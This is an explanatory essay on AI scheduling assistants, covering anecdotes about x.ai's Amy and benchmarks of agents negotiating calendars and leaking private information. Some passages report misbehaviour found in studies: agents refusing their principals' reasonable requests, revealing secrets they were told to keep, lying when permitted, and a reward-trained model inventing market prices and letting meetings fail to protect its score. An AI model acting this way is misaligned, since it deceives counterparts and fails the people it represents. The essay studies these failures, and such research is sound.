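The best account of such an exchange is the Brookings essay, written by a human assistant who worked for Darrell West, the vice president of Governance Studies at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The assistant's job included scheduling, greeting guests, arranging travel and helping with research.

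A technology policy expert emailed to ask for a meeting with West and copied in Amy, x.ai's automated assistant, to schedule it. Amy's first message gave West's human assistant no reason to doubt that a person had written it. Then Amy sent follow-ups late on a Friday and on Sunday night. West's assistant thought this was odd, followed a link in Amy's email signature and found the website of a company that made scheduling software.

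The assistant judged Amy polite, persistent and effective, and probably better than a human at some parts of the job. The assistant wrote that it would have been impossible to guess Amy was software without the link. According to the essay, the Sunday-night email also revealed that Amy was software, so the timing probably raised the suspicion and the link confirmed it.

Bad timing is easy to fix because, as the assistant pointed out, Amy's user could tick a box to stop weekend emails. The essay's other example is harder to fix. West is a devoted fan of the New England Patriots, an American football team, and his assistant knew not to bother him with minor matters on the Monday after a bad loss.

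A current language-model agent could check the score in seconds, but the expert's agent would have no reason to know that West cared about it. West might not want other people's software to collect such facts about him. The software doesn't need them, because his assistant can read the request on Monday and raise it with him on Tuesday. Amy could help more by telling West's assistant what she didn't know, such as how urgent the meeting was, how short it could be and whether the expert could come to West's office.

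In the essay, the writer asks whether Amy could take their job and concludes that it is safe because it requires critical thinking. But Amy was working as the expert's assistant, so the exchange is weak evidence about whether software could have replaced West's assistant, who had to decide how much of West's time the expert should get.

### Where these exchanges go wrong

No published study appears to count how often scheduling software mishandles a human assistant, or to test current models against human assistants in scheduling. Researchers have tested software assistants against each other, but the evidence on exchanges between software and human assistants is mostly anecdotal.

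Clara Labs lists threads between two coordinators among the situations that most scheduling tools handle badly. According to the company, a tool may reply to the other coordinator as if that person were attending the meeting, or lose track of whose calendar it is checking. Clara Labs gives no figures and sells a competing product, but the mistakes it describes are plausible.

A scheduler has to work out the role of each person on an email thread. In one request to Calendar.help, the organizer moved Greg to blind copy and asked Cal, the service's virtual assistant, to "work with Kaitlin" to find an hour for Todd and the organizer the following week. Kaitlin was probably Todd's assistant, although Cranshaw and colleagues don't say so. If she was, she would negotiate the time, but only Todd and the organizer would attend. A program that invited everyone on the thread would have included Kaitlin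 and Greg by mistake.

A scheduling program can mistake a human assistant for the attendee. Suppose Alice's assistant, Ruth, writes, "I'm away on Thursday, but Alice can do 3pm." A program that makes this mistake will rule out Thursday. If it books the time anyway, it may send the invitation only to Ruth and give Bob her phone number instead of Alice's. The word clues in Calendar.help's reply classifier wouldn't have shown who was away.

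A competent reply would say that Bob will call Alice on Thursday at 3pm, ask which number he should use, and promise to send Alice an invitation and copy Ruth. Naming both participants lets Ruth correct a mistake before it reaches anyone's calendar.

The sender's address doesn't always show who wrote an email. Muller and Gruen, in *Working Together Inside an Emailbox*, studied executives and assistants who share a mailbox. If Alice and Ruth shared one, an email from Alice's address might come from either of them, and a scheduler would have to judge from the wording or ask.

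**A scheduler can lose track of whose calendar is meant.** If Ruth replies that "3 works on our side", the scheduler has to interpret this as 3 on Alice's calendar and in Alice's time zone, which may not be Ruth's. People also mix up time zones. In ASI Central's *Who Is Amy Ingram?*, a reporter who spent a few days arranging a phone call through Amy became suspicious when Amy seemed to have made an error. After learning that Amy was software, the reporter reread the emails and found their own mistake, which was writing Pacific Time instead of Eastern. A good confirmation would give each participant's local time, such as 3pm for Bob in New York and noon for Alice in Seattle.

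Researchers have started to work on the underlying problem. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of assistants that serve one user but deal with other people, describes a tested design that gives a model information about who is reading its messages, so it can distinguish its user from everyone else. The design also keeps the model to its user's instructions and private limits when the other side applies pressure. Keeping track of who acts for whom as more people and agents join remains future work.

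For a single meeting, a scheduler could keep a short record of who will attend, who speaks for each of them and what each person may decide. Ruth can accept a time on Alice's behalf, but she can't tell Cal to cancel Bob's other appointments.

In one case, Amy took "busy" on a calendar as final. The Fargo Inc writer, Betty, shared a calendar with her husband. When one of her contacts wanted to meet, Amy replied that the time didn't work for Betty, who almost missed an important meeting. Amy had earlier told her it would stop forwarding its correspondence, so she was less likely to catch the mistake. A human assistant would probably have known which entries belonged to the husband. Amy could have told the contact it would check, and then asked Betty.

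Software can make the same mistake with a human assistant's answer. If Ruth writes that Alice has no time next week, a simple program will offer the week after or give up. But Ruth may mean only that she hasn't yet seen a reason to make room for Bob. A better program would explain that Bob's contract expires on Friday and ask for a 15-minute call or, failing that, Alice's first opening the following week. The reason has to be true, because Ruth will remember a false emergency the next time Bob asks for a meeting.

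When Ruth turns down every time on a ballot, an assistant that knows only Bob's free hours can do little except send more of them. A human assistant in Cal's place could offer to shorten the meeting, send Bob to Alice's office or move one of his other appointments. Bob probably needs this meeting more than Alice does, and he could lose it if his assistant protects his calendar too strictly.

Cal needs Bob's permission to make such offers. Bob could give it in advance, for instance by saying that he would move anything except Thursday's board meeting to see Alice. Cal could then tell Ruth that Bob can free up Tuesday afternoon if that helps. If she moves something for him, Cal should thank her and record the favour, because Bob should be the one to give way the next time Alice needs to reschedule. A scheduler that treats every request as new can't take the favour into account.

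**Repeating requests.** Suppose Ruth writes on Monday that she will ask Alice and reply by Thursday. A program that only registers replies that choose a time will send her a reminder on Wednesday. A competent assistant would thank her, wait until Friday morning and then, if she has not replied, mention what she had said. Reminding her sooner achieves little, because she is waiting for Alice too. It may also annoy her, which is risky because she decides which requests Alice sees. The job candidate who found Cal pushy had no such control and could only complain to the recruiter.

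A current language model would almost certainly interpret each of Ruth's messages correctly, but Bob would still have to tell it what he was willing to give up and how important the meeting was.

### Whether people answer software differently

According to MIT Technology Review, x.ai hoped in 2015 to create an assistant that seemed virtually indistinguishable from a human. But the company's founder, Dennis Mortensen, said in Verdict's *What's your relationship with conversational AI?* that he would much rather tell people upfront that they were dealing with a machine. He also told Big Think that the company didn't want to fool anyone into thinking Amy was human.

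x.ai tried to do both. Amy wrote like a person, and each email ended with a signature that described it as "an artificially intelligent assistant", as Quartz reported. Many people evidently missed this or didn't take it in. The Brookings assistant followed the signature's link and still felt that software had replaced a human "surreptitiously". A line at the bottom of an email is a weak way to tell someone who has no reason to look for it.

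Mortensen told Quartz that x.ai had scheduled hundreds of thousands of events during its beta test, and that 11% of them included at least one email sent just to thank or praise Amy. (Big Think reports 11% of all communication with the assistants, which would be a much larger amount.) One person asked Amy for a lift from the lobby, or at least to be met there, and another suggested a drink before Christmas. These figures don't show how many of the senders knew Amy was software.

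Telling people more clearly that Amy was software didn't always change how they wrote to it. Betty told her contacts that Amy was a virtual assistant, but they still asked Amy to have Betty come ten minutes early. Mortensen, who knew Amy was software, caught himself writing "would you be so kind" to it. People also had a practical reason to be polite, because Amy's users could read the whole exchange, and Mortensen said some thought less of guests who had been rude to it.

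But politeness is a poor measure of what matters to the organizer, because a human assistant could thank Amy warmly and still deal with its request last. The Brookings writer thought people might put software's requests last, but didn't report having done so.

Calendar.help could have provided better evidence, because its users introduced Cal in many ways, from "my scheduling assistant" to "bot". Cranshaw and colleagues didn't compare the replies, and they say more work is needed to find out whether the introduction makes a difference. A simple comparison could still have misled them, since users may have chosen their words to suit the recipient. Paid workers also wrote some of Cal's messages, so calling Cal a bot wasn't entirely accurate.

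Research outside scheduling gives some reason to expect an effect. New Scientist (2025) reported on a study in which Anthropic's model Claude scored messages between people 14.5% higher for politeness and formality than messages to chatbots. People wrote to the chatbots in shorter, more direct and grammatically simpler sentences. But people who write to a chatbot are usually asking for help, and nobody else is waiting for the answer, whereas Ruth knows that her reply to Cal will affect Bob and that he may read it.

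A larger experiment, with 3,552 participants, compared how people played classic economic games of fairness, trust and cooperation against a human and against a language model. According to *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), people tended to hand their own decisions to the model when nobody revealed its involvement. They may have expected other players to treat them worse if those players knew. Organizers could have the same worry about using Cal.

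*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes the evidence on negotiation as mixed. Some studies find strong similarities between how people deal with AI systems and with each other, and others find important differences. This evidence doesn't settle whether an executive's assistant would take longer to answer Cal or be less willing to move a staff meeting for Bob.

If disclosure does slow replies, organizers wait longer, which gives vendors a reason to keep the disclosure inconspicuous. But Ruth can do her job better if she knows the scheduler is automated. She can spell out who will attend and which time zone she means, and contact Bob directly about anything that requires a favour. She also avoids finding out later, as the ASI Central reporter did. The reporter's first reaction was that the exchange had been creepy.

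## Bargaining between two software assistants

If Alice hands her calendar to software instead of to Ruth, her program and Bob's arrange the meeting. Alice's agent can check her calendar and answer at once, so her wishes count from the start and she isn't limited to the times on Bob's ballot. The organizer had an advantage in older products largely because only one side had an assistant. When both sides have one, more depends on how well each agent bargains.

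Neither agent can see the other's calendar, so what each one reveals matters. Suppose Bob likes late meetings and Alice hates them. If Bob's agent asks when Alice is free and hers lists 10:00, 13:00 and 16:00, his will take 16:00. Alice's agent could have offered 10:00 first and kept 16:00 in reserve. *Loyal Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a reply can be honest and useful to the other side but still leave the person the agent represents worse off.

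Language models tend to help whoever is writing to them. Li and Shi (2026) argue in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* that this is the wrong goal for an agent that represents someone. In their example, a buyer asks a car seller's agent for the lowest price the seller would accept, and the agent reveals it even though the seller had told it to keep that figure secret. They tested 13 models on such conversations. Nine failed the person they represented in less than 20% of runs, and three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing that person's reasonable requests. Loyalty instructions and extra training reduced one kind of failure but increased the other. In scheduling, an agent that refused to say anything about Alice's free time would protect her privacy but never book a meeting.

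*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) borrows five duties from the law on people who act for others. Alice's agent would have to reject any time worse than her limit, make only the commitments she has authorized, keep her private reasons private, tell no lies on her behalf, and keep negotiating if the other side stalls. Microsoft's researchers set out to measure whether an agent gets its user the best time available, which these duties don't require.

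### Microsoft's calendar test

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (May 2026) tests an assistant that manages an invitee's calendar for one day. Another agent, the requester, asks for a meeting on the organizer's behalf. The assistant has a score from 0 to 1 for how much the invitee values each slot. The requester has the opposite preferences, so the best slot for one person is the worst for the other. At least three slots are free on both calendars, each with a different value to the invitee. The requester always proposes first and asks for a time that clashes with something in the invitee's calendar. The agents then have at most ten rounds to agree.

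The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the assistant. Gemini 3 Flash always played the requester, so that every assistant faced the same opponent. Each assistant ran once with only a description of its role and tools, and once with added instructions to consult every source and push for the best result for its user.

The first of the test's two measures, outcome optimality, is the share of the available value that the assistant won for its user:

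(value of the booked slot − value of the worst shared free slot) ÷ (value of the best shared free slot − value of the worst)

Suppose Alice's and Bob's calendars have three free slots in common, and Bob's value for each slot is 1 minus Alice's:

| Slot | Value to Alice | Alice's score | Value to Bob | Bob's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 13:00 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
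| 16:00 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

If the agents book 13:00, Alice's assistant scores (0.6 − 0.3) ÷ (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5. The score depends only on where the booked slot falls between her worst and best slots. If Alice valued the slots at 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, booking the last one would still score 0, even though she would like it almost as much as the first.

Alice's and Bob's scores always add up to 1, so one can gain only at the other's expense. Microsoft Research says its results fall well short of what a trustworthy delegate should achieve, but even an excellent assistant would average only about 0.5 over many such meetings against an equally good opponent.

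Real preferences are seldom so completely opposed. If Alice and Bob both disliked late meetings, an assistant that looked for preferences they shared would do better than one that contested every slot. *CalBench* (2026), which is more relevant to groups of assistants, treats scheduling as a cooperative task in which the agents try to disrupt everyone's calendars as little as possible.

The second measure, due diligence, compares each of the assistant's decisions with the one a simple rule would prescribe in the same situation. The rule is to gather the relevant information, open with a slot that suits the user, and concede only after better options have failed. An assistant that matches the rule in four decisions out of five scores 0.8. This helps separate skill from luck, since an assistant that accepts the first offer without looking will sometimes get a good slot.

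Under the rule, holding firm also always counts as good conduct. Microsoft's *Generating data*, part of the test's documentation, lists strangers, clients and the user's own boss among the requesters. Ruth would probably give way to Alice's boss sooner than to a stranger, but the scoring is the same for all requesters. Microsoft Research acknowledges this limitation and notes that pushing a senior executive too hard could damage a valuable relationship.

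### Good scores and a low average

The assistants booked nearly every meeting, but the meeting times scored below the midpoint on average. In the other half of the test, buying a product, they gave away almost all the available value. Instructions to advocate for the user helped GPT-5.4 most, raising its calendar score by 0.21, and barely affected GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1 behaved very differently across sample runs. In one, it refused the clashing time, proposed its user's favourite slot and then held out for the second best. In another, it also proposed the favourite first but soon accepted a poor slot. In a third, it accepted the requester's first proposal without checking the calendar and double-booked its user.

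Microsoft Research also reports that most calendar runs were "robust", meaning that they scored at least 0.5 on both measures. The figure was 63% for GPT-4.1 and 90% for Gemini 3 Flash. The average can still be low if many of these runs scored at or just above 0.5. When three slots are evenly spaced, as in Alice's case, the middle one scores exactly 0.5. An assistant that usually books the middle slot and sometimes the worst one will score 0.5 in most runs but average less than that.

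This is easy to believe for GPT-4.1. If all its other runs scored 0, its robust runs could average up to 0.79 without raising the overall average above 0.5. It is much harder to believe for Gemini 3 Flash, because its robust runs would have to average less than 0.56, which means nearly all of them would have to end on a middling slot.

The two findings may also come from different sets of runs. Microsoft Research doesn't say whether either used the basic instructions or the added ones, and a difference of 0.21 is large enough to move an average across the midpoint. "Below the midpoint" could also describe the four models together, even if Gemini 3 Flash was above it. Microsoft's *Designing experiments* explains how to repeat the published runs but gives no results that would settle the question.

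Later results suggest that models don't always score below the midpoint. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, used an adapted version of the calendar test with the same scoring. All four OpenAI models they tried averaged above 0.5. GPT-4.1 scored 0.673, which is consistent with Microsoft Research's finding that 63% of its runs were robust. The scenarios, opponents and instructions probably differed, and any of these could account for the higher scores. The claim that these assistants often accept a worse time than they could have got is therefore safer than the claim that they usually lose.

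### Proposing first and giving way

The requesters in Microsoft's test may have done well because they proposed first, because the assistants agreed too readily, or both. The requester opened every negotiation, so the test can't separate these causes.

Experiments on price bargaining give some evidence that going first helps. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), buyers paid less on average when they made the first offer than when the seller did. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares 1,080 supply negotiations opened by buyers with 1,080 opened by sellers. Final terms followed the opening offer more closely when the buyer had made it, so the advantage of going first may depend on who goes first. This doesn't prove that opening offers influenced the final terms, because a buyer who needs more goods will probably both ask for more and get more.

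The first time proposed for a meeting also works differently from a buyer's low first offer, which can pull the final price down even if the seller rejects it. In Microsoft's test, the opening request named a time the user couldn't make, so an assistant that checked the calendar had to refuse it. It could then be the first to propose a workable time. An assistant that instead asked the requester for other options gave up that chance.

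There is better evidence that readiness to agree matters. The added instructions improved GPT-5.4's results even though the requester still went first, so at least part of its earlier loss came from how it negotiated. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, found that every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, and some chose it every time under certain conditions. This shows that both causes contributed, since proposing first helps when the other side accepts the first reasonable offer.

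To separate them, researchers could run the same model on both sides with the same instructions, let each side open half the negotiations, and make every opening proposal a time that is free for both. They would also need to swap the two calendars between the sides. Suppose Alice's agent averages 0.4 when Bob's opens. Each explanation predicts a different score when hers opens instead:

| Source of Bob's advantage | Bob's agent opens | Alice's agent opens |
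|---|---|---|
| Proposing first | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Alice's agent gives way more easily than Bob's | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both, in equal measure | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The result in the second row would be surprising if the agents were identical, because neither should concede more easily than the other. It could still happen if the model behaved differently when answering a request than when making one.

The two causes could also reinforce each other. If both agents accept almost any workable time, the one that proposes first will get its preferred time. Repeating the runs with both agents told to hold out for better times would test this, since the effect of going first should then shrink.

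Much of this is already possible with the settings described in Microsoft's *Running benchmarks*, which let experimenters choose a different model for each side and tell the assistant to push back and persist. The documented settings don't include who proposes first, so experimenters would probably have to change Microsoft's published code to control that. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a useful example for such a test. In it, 13 language-model agents bargained over prices against a simulated opponent with fixed rules, and either side could open. Because the opponent's rules stay the same, a difference in results can't come from one opponent being more agreeable than another.

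### Holding out for a preferred time

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no advantage in speaking first when both agents had the same instructions. The two agents had to arrange a one-hour meeting between team leaders in the same organization, neither of whom had authority over the other. The experiment used 50 pairs of calendars with eight hourly slots each. Each leader preferred an hour when the other was busy, and only one slot was acceptable to both. In one pair, the first leader wanted 11:00, the second wanted 13:00, and only 9:00 was free for both.

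Each agent could see only its own principal's calendar. An agent could place a hold on a slot, and the meeting was booked once both agents held the same one. In the ordinary runs, both were instructed to propose their principal's preferred time and represent the calendar accurately. Every run produced a meeting, and 97% ended on a slot acceptable to the first speaker's principal, nearly always the shared compromise. The first speaker got its principal's preferred hour in 2.7% of runs and a time that was bad for its principal in about 0.5%.

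This suggests that going first gives little advantage when there is an obvious compromise. It doesn't show what would happen in Microsoft's test, where the agents had at least three free slots to choose from. With just one hour free for both, an agent could gain more only by getting the other to book over an existing commitment.

Smith and colleagues then told the first agent to argue for its principal's preferred hour and hold out for it. It won that hour in more than a third of runs, but about another third ended without a meeting. On a scale where a preferred hour counts as 1, an acceptable one as 0.5, and an inconvenient one or no meeting as 0, the first principal's average stayed at about 0.51. The other principal's average, scored the same way, would have fallen from about 0.5 to about 0.14.

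Pressure had a similar effect. When the first agent could file complaints about the other side, it won its preferred hour in just over half of runs, but most of the rest ended with no meeting. These figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because the researchers didn't let the agent compromise and, by mistake, gave these negotiations a lower limit on messages. An agent with permission to lie did best, winning its preferred hour in about 70% of runs, and fewer negotiations broke down.

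The result depended heavily on which model represented the other principal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never gave up its principal's time in response to argument alone, and nearly always offered the compromise instead. Many of those negotiations failed because the first agent refused it. Two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini, gave in to argument in roughly half of runs or more. If Alice's agent uses such a model, she could lose an hour she had already committed to something else just because Bob's agent kept insisting.

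Microsoft Research found a related weakness when it told requesters to manipulate the assistant. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused such calendar requests with any regularity. The other three models usually kept negotiating and got substantially worse times than they had with honest requesters.

### Training a small model to bargain

Hua and colleagues tried to train an agent to stop giving way. Their method, SocialRL, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many negotiations and adjusts towards choices that lead to higher scores. They applied it to a model with four billion parameters, small enough to run cheaply, in six kinds of negotiation. In the calendar version, the model's reward was its outcome-optimality score at the end of each negotiation, or zero if no meeting resulted.

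| Model | Average calendar score |
|---|---|
| Small model before training | 0.301 |
| Small model after calendar training | 0.540 |
| Small model after training on all six kinds | 0.742 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.573 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.643 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.702 |

The small model matched or beat much larger models that had no special training for this task. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is too small to mean much, because its own score varied by about 0.04 between evaluations, which used only ten scenarios. Among the larger models, newer ones did not always negotiate better, since GPT-4.1 beat both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 did best of the four, but it is no longer among the newest models.

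Practice in other kinds of bargaining seems to have helped with calendars. The most successful version trained on calendars first, and its calendar score kept rising while it learned two games about dividing goods. A player does well in those games by protecting what it values most and giving up what it values least, which is also useful when choosing a meeting time. But the order of training mattered, and two other orders produced calendar scores of 0.541 and 0.641.

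The researchers compared the calendar-trained model with a version trained only on buying products, to see what calendar training had changed. The table shows the figures they reported and two that can be calculated from them, because a negotiation that ends without a meeting scores 0.

| Result | Without calendar training | With calendar training |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting at the best slot | 16% | 38% |
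| Meeting at a slot in between | 21% | 27% |
| Meeting at a time that scored 0 | 55% | 9% |
| No meeting | 8% | 26% |

The trained model mostly stopped accepting the worst times, but it failed more than three times as often to arrange a meeting. The scoring encourages this because no meeting and the worst slot both count as 0, so refusing the worst slot doesn't lower the model's score. But Alice might much prefer a meeting at 16:00 to none, and Bob, whose wishes don't affect the score, loses the meeting too.

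How much this matters depends on the meeting. Training raised the average calendar score from 0.268 to 0.540, a gain of 0.272 per negotiation, but caused 18 more failures in every hundred. It would therefore be worthwhile unless going from the worst slot to no meeting did more than about one and a half times as much harm as going from the best slot to the worst. Training would probably be worthwhile for a casual catch-up, but it would not be for a call about a contract that expires on Friday. The simplest safeguard would be for the agent to ask Alice before letting a negotiation fail.

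Rewarding an agent only for results can also teach it to mislead. In negotiations over second-hand goods, the trained model sometimes made up market prices to support its offers. Hua and colleagues treat this as a flaw, but nothing in the reward discouraged it. In scheduling, Alice's agent could similarly claim that she is busy during a free hour, and Bob's agent couldn't check because it can't see her calendar.

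## Coordinating several assistants without exposing calendars

In Microsoft's calendar test, one person could gain only at the other's expense. Assistants can have trouble coordinating even when everyone shares the goal of finding the time that disrupts the group least. The best time depends on what each person would have to move, and each assistant knows this only for its own user. Sharing this information helps the assistants choose well, but it also reveals private matters. If Ben's assistant reports every week that he can't move his Tuesday 9:00 appointment, his colleagues may guess that he is having medical treatment.

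Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. Modi and Veloso named it the multiagent agreement problem (MAP) in *Bumping Strategies for the Multiagent Agreement Problem*. Each program has to satisfy its own constraints and agree with the others on an answer, such as a meeting's start time. Modi and Veloso studied a difficult version in which meetings arrive one after another and privacy limits what the programs may tell each other. *Conflict Negotiation Among Personal Calendar Agents* (Berry, Albright and colleagues, 2006) reports on deploying PTIME, a personal calendar agent, and lists coordination among agents as one of the challenges.

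In this invented example, Ana, Ben and Cho need an hour together. The numbers are displacement costs, and 0 means the person is free.

| Time | Ana | Ben | Cho | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 11:00 | 0 | 1 | impossible | – |
| 14:00 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 16:00 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Someone who could see the whole table and wanted the lowest total would choose 14:00. Each assistant can see only one column.

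### Three protocols

A protocol is a fixed set of messages and rules for answering them. In the three protocols described here, the negotiation is run by one participant's program, which is Ana's in the example.

In **IMAP**, or incremental MAP, Ana's program collects everyone's cost for every slot. Ben's program sends 3, 1, 0, 2, and Cho's sends 1, impossible, 1, 0. A busy slot counts as possible only if its current commitment can move to a free slot. Ana's program adds the three people's costs for each slot, picks 14:00 and announces it.

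This finds the best-rated time with very few messages, but it gives Ana's program Ben's and Cho's complete lists, including their ratings for slots that could never have been chosen. IMAP also schedules each meeting on its own, without moving earlier group meetings, so it may fill a slot that would be better kept for the next meeting.

In **SD-MAP**, adapted from a method by Modi and Veloso, Ana's program proposes one slot at a time, in calendar order, and the others reply only that it is possible or impossible. The meeting goes in the first slot that nobody rules out. Here that is 9:00, so Ana's program stops after one proposal, having received one fact about each invitee. Ben has to move something that costs him 3 to move, because his program gives the same answer for a costly move as for a free hour.

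"SD" stands for scheduling difficulty, which determines when a new meeting may displace an old one. A program adds up the difficulty weights of the other people in each meeting, and lets the new meeting take the slot only if the old one has a lower total. If everyone has a weight of 1, a meeting of five can displace a meeting of two. The programs then look for a new slot for the displaced meeting, and return it to its original slot if they can't find one. What the meetings are about doesn't affect the decision.

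**DSM** limits how many slots the programs discuss. It follows a mechanism from *A Faithful Mechanism for Incremental Multi-Agent Agreement Problems* (Farhadi and Jennings, 2021) for self-interested programs that try to keep their information private. Ana's program offers a few slots that suit her. Ben's and Cho's programs score each one from 0 (impossible) to 11 (free), with lower scores for slots that require more disruptive rescheduling. Ana's program then picks the best slot that everyone can make, or offers another batch.

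If Ana's program offers only 9:00 and 11:00, it has to book 9:00, at a total cost of 4. Had it added 14:00, that slot would have won, but Ben and Cho would each have disclosed one more score. The program decides how many slots, *L*, to offer by estimating the value of each possible number:

*P* × (*v* + *w*) − *θ* × *c* × *L* − *β* × (1 − *P*)

*P* is the chance that at least one offered slot suits everyone, *v* is how well the slots suit Ana on average, and *w* is a bonus for reaching agreement. A failed round carries a penalty of *β*, and each slot disclosed carries a penalty of *θ* × *c*, so a high *θ* keeps the list short. As with ballots, *P* rises with the number of slots offered. When *θ* is 0, only *v* favors a shorter list, because it falls as the program adds slots that suit Ana less.

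DSM also deducts more points from people who claim more inconvenience. The deduction is 11 minus the score, so Ben loses 3 points for an honest 8 for 9:00 and 9 points for an exaggerated 2. He gets the points back, sometimes with a bonus for flexibility, only if the group picks that slot. If his exaggeration pushes the meeting to an hour when he is free, he loses the 9 points. With an honest score, the group would have picked 9:00 and he would have got his 3 points back. This has the same purpose as the Clarke tax, and likewise works only if people care about the points.

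### CalBench

*CalBench*, built at Stanford, tests these protocols and language-model agents on the same 90 tasks. Each task has five agents with private 16-slot calendars, and five meetings that arrive one after another. Three agents attend each meeting, so every agent has three to arrange. At first, personal errands fill 60%, 80% or 100% of a calendar, apart from slots the generator keeps free so that a solution exists. Between two and six of the errands can't move.

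For each meeting, the language-model agents first discuss times in direct messages or group chats. They can contact someone outside the meeting, who may then move a conflicting earlier meeting. Finally, each participant separately submits a slot and any changes to its own calendar. Scheduling succeeds only if all three participants choose the same slot and every earlier meeting still matches across its participants' calendars.

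In half the tasks, every movable commitment has a displacement cost of 1, and in the other half, errands have a cost of 1, 2 or 3. The language models received these as 1, 10 and 100 because they had treated 1, 2 and 3 as about the same in trial runs. A solver with access to every calendar calculates the schedule with the lowest total displacement cost. An agent's excess cost is the displacement cost to the person it represents, minus that person's cost in the solver's schedule, counting only the meetings that took place.

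To measure leakage, CalBench assumes that an agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that another person is busy in any given slot, then looks at how far that belief moves:

leakage = sum over all slots of |belief after the messages − 0.5|

If Ana's agent reads Ben's messages and raises three beliefs from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers one from 0.5 to 0.2, the leakage is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.5. Learning that Ben is free counts as much as learning that he is busy, and every slot has equal weight, whether it holds a haircut or a job interview. CalBench adds up leakage over a game and subtracts an allowance of five slots for each person.

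When commitments differed in cost, the protocols did as follows:

| Protocol | Meetings booked | Excess cost | Messages per meeting | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP | 100% | 0.32 | 2.0 | 12.40 |
| DSM, up to 12 slots per offer | 99.1% | 0.46 | 2.8 | 23.55 |
| SD-MAP | 63.1% | 3.64 | 7.3 | 0.08 |
| DSM, up to 2 slots per offer | 48.9% | 2.08 | 4.4 | 0.00 |

The protocols that kept calendars private failed to book a third or more of the meetings, and the meetings they booked had a higher measured cost. A leakage of 0.00 means that the cautious version of DSM stayed within the allowance, not that it revealed nothing. That version set *θ* at 10, and the rest of its formula can change by at most 1.5, so offering a second slot would never have been worthwhile unless *c* was very small.

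SD-MAP's displacement rule can't have made any difference here, because every meeting had three participants with equal weights and none counted as easier to move than another. SD-MAP's success rate may be low because its programs accept any slot whose errand is movable, whereas IMAP's also check that there is another slot for the errand.

The leakage figure for IMAP is too low. CalBench counts any cost that Ben's program reports as evidence that he could make the slot, so his 3 for 9:00 and his 0 for 14:00 each add 0.5, though he would probably mind disclosing the 3 much more. The measure ignores the size of the costs, which would also explain why IMAP's leakage is exactly 12.40 in both halves of the benchmark.

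### How seven language models did

CalBench mixed different models in the same game, so an agent's results depended partly on its partners. "Equal" and "varied" in this table refer to the displacement costs.

| Model | Booked, equal | Booked, varied | Leakage, equal | Leakage, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.6% | 84.4% | 19.18 | 15.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.7% | 84.2% | 13.68 | 12.85 |
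| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 93.3% | 79.3% | 10.49 | 8.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | 81.7% | 8.87 | 8.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.2% | 78.5% | 8.90 | 7.21 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 83.2% | 76.8% | 5.33 | 4.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 77.0% | 5.30 | 3.49 |

None of the seven models matched IMAP, a program that adds up three columns of numbers and booked every meeting. The models all date from before June 2026, and stronger ones have come out since, but those could at best tie with IMAP on this measure. Language models are more useful for the step before, working out from a real calendar how much moving a commitment would inconvenience someone, which CalBench skips by supplying the figures.

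When costs varied, the models that revealed more also tended to book more meetings. This doesn't show that revealing more helped, because agreeing on a time reveals that someone can attend then. The comparison also included only seven models.

DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked the most in both halves, but its average excess cost was only 0.18 when all commitments cost the same and 0.38 when their costs varied. GPT-5.4 Mini leaked less than a third as much. Leaking less did little harm with equal costs, where no model's excess cost was above 0.44, but with varied costs GPT-5.4 Mini's was 1.49, the highest of the seven models.

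Those figures come from CalBench's discussion of its results and use the 1-2-3 scale. Its main results table has different averages, apparently on the 1-10-100 scale that the agents saw. With varied commitments, Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest excess cost in the discussion (0.24) but the second highest in the table (6.49). The scale can't fully explain the differences, because the two sets of averages also disagree when every commitment costs 1. In both sets, GPT-5.4 Mini had the highest excess cost with varied commitments and DeepSeek had a far lower one, so the contrast between those two models is more reliable than any claim about Llama.

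The leakage figures are rough too. After each meeting, CalBench asked every agent how its beliefs about the others' calendars had changed, and counted only changes in the right direction. It also had Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models under test, read the messages from 90 games and make the same judgement. Gemini found about two and a half times as much leakage as the agents had reported, so CalBench treats the agents' reports as a lower bound. However, only 53% of the changes the agents reported were in the right direction, barely better than chance, so some of what CalBench counted may have been lucky guesses.

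### When an assistant doesn't mention costs

GPT-5.4 Mini communicated as much as the other models but mentioned its own costs or constraints less often, at a rate of 6.3% compared with 29.2% for the rest. In meetings with varied costs, it sent 3.44 messages per meeting, compared with DeepSeek's 3.24. It also proposed times and reported its availability at least as often as the other models.

This can shift the burden unfairly. If Ben's agent writes only that he can make either 9:00 or 14:00, the others have no reason to avoid 9:00. Ana is free then, so her agent will probably choose it. Compared with the best schedule, the resulting schedule is 1 point better for Ana, the same for Cho, and 3 points worse for Ben. If his agent had added that 9:00 would be hard to move, the group could have met at 14:00.

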